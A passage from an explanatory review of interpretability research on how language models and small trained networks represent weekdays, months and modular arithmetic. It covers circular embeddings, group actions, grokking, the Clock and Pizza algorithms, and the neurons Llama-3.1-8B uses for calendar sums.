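| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the family | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

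The effect is strong along the ring and modest in other directions, except in GPT-2 XL, where it appears only along the ring. Some of the effect comes from the output vocabulary, which has a token for each day and none for the points between them. Excluding the day names from the output distribution weakened the pattern but did not remove it, and many unrelated tokens also rose and fell seven times around the ring.

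The points between days could most naturally represent time of day. If Monday and Tuesday were positions on a continuous clock, moving halfway between them would change the time by twelve hours. Gupta and colleagues collected activations from sentences that named an hour and a day. The hour shifted the day along the ring, with early times closer to the previous day and late times closer to the next, but never by more than 6.3°. Neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, so the largest shift corresponds to about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

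They then tested whether moving along the ring changed the time the model predicted. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute. A move of the same length in a direction off the ring that separates late from early times shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. A random move of that length shifted it by less than 0.03 hours. The model therefore represents the hour at that token, but it uses directions off the ring to do so.

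Activations between two days on the circle could also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied which day was more likely. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved inward along one day's spoke (the line from the centre to that day), and their distance from the centre fell by 21 to 27 per cent. When the sentence favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke instead. The activations formed two clear clusters for days two or three steps apart. For neighbouring days, the clusters were too close to separate cleanly, so the evidence is weakest for the arcs between neighbouring days, which matter most to the continuous interpretation.

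**Natural text** didn't fill these arcs either. Gupta and colleagues subtracted each context's mean, which cut the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 ring radii and left seven clusters in the same positions. They had not rotated any context's days to line them up, so the clusters would have smeared into one another if contexts had turned the ring by different amounts.

### The evidence for continuity

Gupta and colleagues dispute two earlier results, including the smooth change in probabilities that Wurgaft and colleagues found when they steered along the weekday curve. They argue that at layer 28 the activation is so close to the output that it maps fairly directly to logits. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday then gives both days similar scores, and the probability shifts smoothly even if the model has no state between the two. On the same questions, moving the activation at the day's token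 in layer 2 gave the step-like response.

The other is an observation by Engels and colleagues that phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" move Mistral 7B's activation towards the previous or next day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts but question the interpretation because the shifts are small, mentioning the weather has the same effect, and moving along the ring barely affects the predicted hour.

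Engels and colleagues have other evidence that these experiments don't address. In the autoencoder's weekday plane for Mistral 7B, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and in the month plane, "winter" lies between December and January. Gupta and colleagues could not have found words like these because they searched only web text that ended in one of the seven day names. Still, "weekend" may be an eighth discrete state. A continuous action would also need something halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, which has no obvious word.

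Gupta and colleagues caution that their curve depends on their method of interpolation, and that a different path between the days might pass through less sensitive regions. They add that researchers don't yet know what causes regions of low sensitivity, or how reliably these regions mark the activations a model normally produces. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, which makes them a favourable case for finding discrete states. The paper leaves continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

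### Which group the results allow

If the group includes every rotation, the orbit of Monday is the whole circle, so every point on it must represent something, including the points on the arcs between the days. An action of C₇ does not require this of the arcs.

The difference also appears in the sensitivity measurements. Let F(x) be the model's response to an activation at point x on the ring, and let R(θ) be a turn by θ. Suppose that turning the activation changes the response by a matrix P(θ) that preserves lengths, as a matrix that only exchanges the days' probabilities would. Then, for a small further turn ε,

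‖F(R(θ+ε)x) − F(R(θ)x)‖ = ‖P(θ)[F(R(ε)x) − F(x)]‖ = ‖F(R(ε)x) − F(x)‖.

The right-hand side doesn't contain θ, so if the equation holds for every angle, the response must change at the same speed all around the ring. This contradicts the step-like response. Under C₇, the equation only has to hold for multiples of 51.4°, so the speed can rise and fall between days as long as the pattern repeats seven times. Seven equal minima in the speed are therefore compatible with a cyclic action but not with a rigid continuous one.

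However, the sensitivity pattern can't rule out every continuous action. A model could represent time unevenly, so that most of Monday occupied a short stretch of the ring and the time around midnight a long one. "One hour later" would then move a point by different distances at different times of day, and the response could be step-like even though every point had a meaning. The clock experiments count against this possibility, because they tested for such meanings and revealed almost none that affected the predictions.

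They also count against finite groups larger than C₇. The 168 hours of the week form a cyclic group. If this group acted by equal rotations of the weekday plane, "one hour later" would be a turn of 2.1°, and the hours of a single day would spread across most of the gap to the next day. Instead, they stay within 6.3° of the day's centre.

The seven minima don't prove C₇ either, because a curve drawn through any seven distinct states, in any order, might have a minimum at each one. To show that "one day later" acts on these states, an experiment has to apply the same rotation to all of them.

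The step-like response would make that experiment easier to pass. Because the weekdays are unevenly spaced, a turn of exactly 51.4° can miss the next centroid by up to 8.4°. At layer 2, a miss of that size should hardly change the output, so the model could still treat the rotated activation as the correct day. The rotation would then act correctly on the seven days as the model distinguishes them, even though it only approximately maps one centroid to the next. Any operator that lands close enough to the right day would get the same score, so the experimenter should report the geometric error alongside the answers.

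## Whether the model computes with the group law

A model can answer "two days after Thursday" correctly by composing shifts, looking up the answer in a stored table, or using ordinary addition, so telling these methods apart requires tracing the steps inside the network. Researchers first did this in small networks trained only on a group operation. A sound method should find the group law in these networks, which makes them useful controls for the same search in a language model.

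### Adding on a circle of 113 numbers

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 follows 4. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it memorized those and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all of the others correctly. A table of memorized answers could not have produced this late improvement, which researchers call grokking.

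The network had learned to add by rotating:

1. It places each number a on several circles, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and each circle has its own frequency k.
2. Its attention and MLP combine the coordinates of a and b. (The MLP is the part of a layer that processes one position at a time, using simple units called neurons.) The result follows the identities

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
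   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)) on every circle and adds the results. The total is largest when c is the correct sum.

Multiplying two rotation matrices produces the identities in step 2, so this step is the group law. It also gives 100 + 50 and 20 + 17 the same result, because 150 and 37 differ by 113, one full cycle.

The main network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the scores across frequencies rules it out.

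Nanda and colleagues checked each step. The output weights read ten directions from the MLP, and the predicted sines and cosines explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation along each. Five cosine terms explained 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is stronger evidence than the circles alone, because it shows that the network depends on these circles and little else.

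### Matrices or cosets

Rotations are only one kind of group representation. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks use the same method for any finite group. The network would turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them to get ρ(ab), and score each answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when ρ(abc⁻¹) is the identity matrix, as it is when c = ab. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the score in step 3 apart from a constant.

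Chughtai and colleagues tested the idea on S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the order in which two rearrangements are applied matters. The network had one hidden layer, and its embeddings (the vectors it assigns to its inputs) used only 17 of a possible 120 dimensions. Those 17 match the sign representation of S₅, which is a single number, and the "standard" representation, whose 4×4 matrices have 16 entries. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits. They also reported finding the product ρ(ab) in the hidden neurons.

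Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same group and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron responded in the same way to all members of a coset, which is the set made by multiplying every member of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the group) by one fixed element. In S₅, for example, the rearrangements that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, and those that send 1 to 5 form one of its cosets.

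Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left input to a number that depends on the right input. In one example, both numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the input's coset. They sum to zero if and only if the product sends 1 to 5, so a nonzero total rules that possibility out. The neurons output zero for negative totals, so the network needs further neurons with the signs reversed. There are 25 facts of this kind, one for each pair of objects, and together they identify any rearrangement, so the network doesn't have to multiply two matrices.

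Stander and colleagues tested this account by damaging the networks in ways that it predicts should or shouldn't matter:

- Removing the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.
- Reversing the sign of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100 per cent, but reversing only one reduced it to zero.
- Letting neurons respond to the absolute value of their total kept accuracy at 100 per cent and made the networks more confident in the correct answers.

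The last result makes sense if the network only has to detect whether a total is zero, and the matrix account gives no reason to expect it. Stander and colleagues also failed to find the matrix products that Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and proved that counting the cosets two elements share produces logits that correlate with the traces. The 84.8 per cent figure therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, even though it closely matches a precise prediction.

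In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconciled the matrix and coset accounts. They found that the network stores a few vectors that the representation's matrices permute among themselves. For the standard representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The neurons compare these vectors in pairs, which explains both the matrices and the constant values on cosets.

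In this account, the logit for an answer z to the product xy depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Multiplying both x and z on the left by the same element g therefore leaves the logit unchanged, as does multiplying both y and z on the right. The computation itself is then equivariant, not just a set of vectors. A tester can measure this from the inputs and logits alone, without first working out what any neuron does.

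Wu and colleagues also turned their explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. The program could not guarantee that accuracy for the rest of the networks, so the explanation probably still misses something in them.

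### Two ways to add on the same circle

Even for modular addition, a circle of embeddings doesn't determine the algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. Both placed the numbers on circles. According to Zhong and colleagues, the first network uses the Clock algorithm, which adds angles as Nanda and colleagues described. The second uses the Pizza algorithm, which starts by averaging the two numbers' embeddings.

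A clock face shows how averaging can work. The midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4, and the midpoint between 2 and 6 lies in the same direction but closer to the centre. The midpoint between 9 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 10. All three pairs add up to 8 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network can find the sum from which line a midpoint lies on, treating the line's two ends alike. This needs an operation like taking an absolute value, but it doesn't require multiplying the coordinates of a and b.

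The method has trouble with opposite numbers. The numbers 1 and 7 also add up to 8, but their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The logits show this weakness:

- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

If a and c both increase by one, the Clock logit stays the same. The Pizza logit changes because a − b has changed, so a single Pizza circle isn't fully equivariant, even though it gives the right answer for most pairs.

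| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the logits' gradients for the two inputs | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance (low if logits depend on a − b) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 100% | 91.4% |

The constant-attention network answered 32.8 per cent of the sums correctly with only one circle. Extra circles help because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be nearly opposite on another.

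Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed this division in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and applied PCA to each group's inputs. In both networks, two components explained over 99 per cent of the variation and formed a filled disc, which is the shape you get by adding two points on a circle. The Clock algorithm would have produced a ring. The neurons in the supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of Pizza.

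Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on logits and gradients, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the neurons' inputs. The networks could share their first step and still make different errors, but the two teams do disagree about how the ordinary-attention network adds. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, offer a description that covers both. The responses of a set of neurons with frequency 15 repeat every 59/15, or about 3.9, numbers, so a neuron that responds to a also responds to a + 4. Each set narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining several sets leaves only one. The Chinese remainder theorem similarly identifies a number by its remainders. Since 59 is prime, its cyclic group has no nontrivial proper subgroups to provide exact remainders, so the network can only approximate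 the theorem.

The circles themselves are much less controversial. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them in networks trained on modular addition. Classifiers often place their categories at equal distances from one another, which takes 58 dimensions for 59 categories. These networks use circles in a plane instead, and the circle usually becomes visible in the last layer first and settles in the embeddings later. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extends the result to an image generator, which combines periodic features using the same trigonometric identities.

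Finding such structure depends on testing for the right group. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, and earlier analyses found that they used nearly every frequency, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a Fourier transform for the wrong group. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before returning to 1, so multiplying two of these numbers adds their exponents modulo 6. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies remain. Likewise, a messy spectrum over the calendar order would not rule out a computation that uses some other group.

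### From August to February in Llama

Llama-3.1-8B learned about months from text rather than from a table of sums modulo 12. Feucht and colleagues asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?", covering every month and every offset up to two years. They did the same for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock. When the offset was at most one cycle, the model answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours.

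Most of the errors came from questions that pass the end of the cycle. The table groups all the questions by their ordinary sum, with January and Monday numbered 1. For example, "Six months after August" has the sum 14, which is between one and two cycles.

| Ordinary sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| One to two cycles | 68% | 88% | 81% |
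| Two to three cycles | 31% | 25% | 18% |

If the model rotated around a circle of months, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January". The results suggest that the model still treats January as the start of a sequence. But large offsets are probably also rarer in text, so behaviour alone can't show whether the model rotates. Feucht and colleagues therefore examined its internals.

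#### Finding where the inputs combine

The experiments used interchange interventions, which copy part of the model's state from one question to another. The experimenter runs the model on "six months after October" and saves an activation, then runs it on "two months after April" and inserts the saved activation at the same layer and position. If the inserted activation carries only the starting month, the answer should change from June to December, which is two months after October.

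A whole activation carries the offset and much else besides the month. Distributed alignment search finds a smaller part to copy. It uses a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and changes the activation h of the original question to

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh),

where h′ is the saved activation. Only the part of h within those k directions changes. A training procedure adjusts R, but not the model, until the interventions give the predicted answers as often as possible. Feucht and colleagues used up to 8 directions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and ordinary addition. They trained R on 3,584 pairs of questions and tested it on 512 others.

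The table shows how often intervening at the last token of the question, in layer 18 of 32, gave the predicted answer. The intervention was just before the MLP in the first two columns and just after it in the last.

| Task | Starting concept or number | Offset or second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Ordinary addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

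The success rate for swapping the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points after the MLP in layer 18, so this MLP seems to be where the model combines the month with the offset. Ordinary addition has the same turning point, although its two inputs are harder to separate.

These success rates show where the information is but not how the model combines it, since the swaps would work equally well if the model used a lookup table.

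Feucht and colleagues then searched for the circle with the method Engels and colleagues had used for the starting day. They found a circle throughout the layers at the word that names the month. But at the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had appeared. They searched only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a faint circle in other directions. Still, if the model rotated along the month circle to get its answer, one would expect to find the circle where the inputs combine.

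#### Moving a sum between questions

The most direct evidence comes from copying activations between ordinary sums and calendar questions. If the model represents the month as the number 14 at that point, copying the answer part of the activations for "6+8=" into a month question should produce "February". At layer 18, this kind of intervention produced the matching calendar answer at least 40 per cent of the time in all three families. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without intervention.

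Feucht and colleagues also copied in the other direction, from calendar questions into addition prompts. When they copied the answer part of "six months after August", the model tended to output 14, which is 8 (for August) plus 6. Across the month questions, it gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and it never output a month. Even when the model had answered a month question incorrectly, the copied activation gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. For "twenty months after October", for example, the model had often computed 30 but failed to convert it to June.

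#### Three and fifteen

These interventions can test which group the model uses. "Two months after January" gives the sum 2 + 1 = 3, and "three months after December" gives 3 + 12 = 15. The answer to both is March, because 3 and 15 are the same element of the cyclic group of order 12. A model that adds within this group does not need to represent the two sums differently. In the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113, the sums 3 and 116 lie at the same point on every circle.

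Activations from month questions with sums of 3 and 15 would both give March if copied into another month question, so the test copies them into an addition prompt, whose answer can be 3 or 15. At layer 18, activations from questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers. Llama-3.1-8B therefore distinguishes 3 from 15 when it adds, and treats them alike only once it converts the sum to a month.

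The model could compute the answer in both ways at once, with a cyclic calculation that these interventions miss. The absence of a month circle at the last token is evidence against this. So is the model's accuracy, which is much lower for sums above 24 than for sums up to 12, because addition modulo 12 would treat 3, 15 and 27 alike.

#### Circles of ten

The model does use circles at layer 18, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary sums to predict sin(2πn/T) and cos(2πn/T), where n is the sum, for every period T from 1 to 150. The clearest periods included 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. With the same probes, they also found circles of period 2, 5 and 10 in the activations for calendar questions.

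These circles are linear representations of the cyclic group of order 100, because all six periods divide 100. They can't distinguish 14 from 114, which fits the model's tendency to output a copied sum plus 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds in calendar questions, where the sums are always small. So the model does add with a group law, but the groups come from the decimal system rather than the calendar.

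To test whether these circles affect the answer, Feucht and colleagues changed an activation so that its circles encoded a different sum. For example, changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The method worked on average in all four tasks, but they had to make each circle ten times its natural size. Even then, the results varied between questions. The method mostly worked for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January".

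Activations that large lie well outside what the model normally produces, so the experiment shows that the directions can control the answer, but not that they alone normally control it. Copying activations between questions gives better evidence of the normal mechanism because the model itself produced the copied values.

#### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues also found neurons that do much of the adding. They looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output lies largely in the directions that carry the answer to an ordinary sum. Only 28 passed the threshold, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that MLP. The same search found 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28, and 26 for hours, all but one among the 28.

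| Task | Accuracy with all neurons | Only these 28 in layer 18 | Without these 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Ordinary addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The calendar rows cover offsets of up to one cycle. The researchers selected the 28 neurons using ordinary sums, so the neurons' importance for calendar questions is good evidence of a shared mechanism. The model still does better than chance without them, which means other parts must contribute too.

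Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation. In calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting concept and another that depends mainly on the offset. One neuron's first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second is high when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The multiplication lets the neuron respond to particular combinations of start and offset, much as the products do in the trigonometric identities.

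The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds, to the circle for its period. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-10 vectors add up to one that points to 2, the last digit of 22. The two neurons with period 2 distinguish odd from even sums. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two, the model gave more probability to the numbers next to the right answer.

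Weekdays fit this account least well. If Monday is 1, copied weekday sums come out four too high, so a sum of 6 appears as 10. This suggests that the model numbers Monday as 5. But in the experiments that changed the circles directly, numbering Saturday as 0 and Monday as 2 gave the most consistent results. The two numberings agree on the last digit for Saturday and Sunday and disagree for the other five days. Feucht and colleagues chose both after seeing results, and they acknowledge they don't understand how the model numbers weekdays. There is strong evidence that weekday sums use the shared neurons, but the evidence that the model computes a particular sum such as "3 + 5" is weaker for weekdays than for months.

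### Rotations in open families

Numbers themselves are an open family, and models still place them on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the arrangement as a helix. A simple version gives the number n the coordinates

n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T),

with a separate sine and cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding 3 moves the first coordinate forward by 3 and turns every circle by its own angle: 108° for period 10 and 10.8° for period 100. These operations compose like the integers, and repeating one never leads back to the start, because the first coordinate keeps growing.

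The numbers 4 and 14 share a point on the circle of period 10, but the first coordinate and the longer period distinguish them. A tester who looked only at that circle could conclude that the numbers form a cycle of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same periods in the model's neurons and outputs. A neuron whose response repeats every T numbers often raises and lowers the logits of number tokens with the same period. The final logits repeat most clearly every ten numbers and are generally higher for smaller answers.

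Models can also apply such shifts through fixed weights. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model tracks how many characters are already on the line, and the activations for different counts lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. Some attention heads rotate this curve to line it up with a similar curve for the line width. The offset between the two curves lets the model detect that the line is nearly full.

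The rotation is part of the model's weights, so the same matrix has to work for every count. This makes it closer to a group action than an operator that a researcher fits afterwards. But adding characters never leads back to the lowest count, so this rotation, like the one fitted to the half-circle earlier, is a shift along an open ordering.

### Other models and other questions

Feucht and colleagues caution that their mechanism may not exist outside Llama-3.1-8B. Other models have some of the same components, including circles of weekdays and decimal features for numbers, but may not combine them in the same way. GPT-2, for example, has a circle of months but can hardly answer month questions. Haim and McNamee found that Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B use the starting month in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. Either a cyclic calculation or ordinary addition could produce that pattern.

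A replication could start by copying activations between sums and calendar questions in these models. Gemma would be a useful comparison because its tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so it has no single token for 14. If Gemma also adds before converting the sum to a month, the mechanism doesn't depend on having a single token for the sum.

The wording of the question also matters. Llama's accuracy was 81 per cent on the standard question but 19 per cent when Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth. Removing the 28 neurons lowered the latter to 13 per cent. The neurons seem to contribute here too, but Llama answers so few of these questions correctly that there is little success to explain.

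The experiments also covered only questions that move forward in time. In the cyclic group of order 12, "four months before" and "eight months after" are the same operation, so a model that computes with this group should treat them alike. If Llama uses ordinary arithmetic for both, "four months before July" should produce 7 − 4 = 3 at layer 18, and "eight months after July" should produce 7 + 8 = 15. Copying both activations into an addition prompt would test this.
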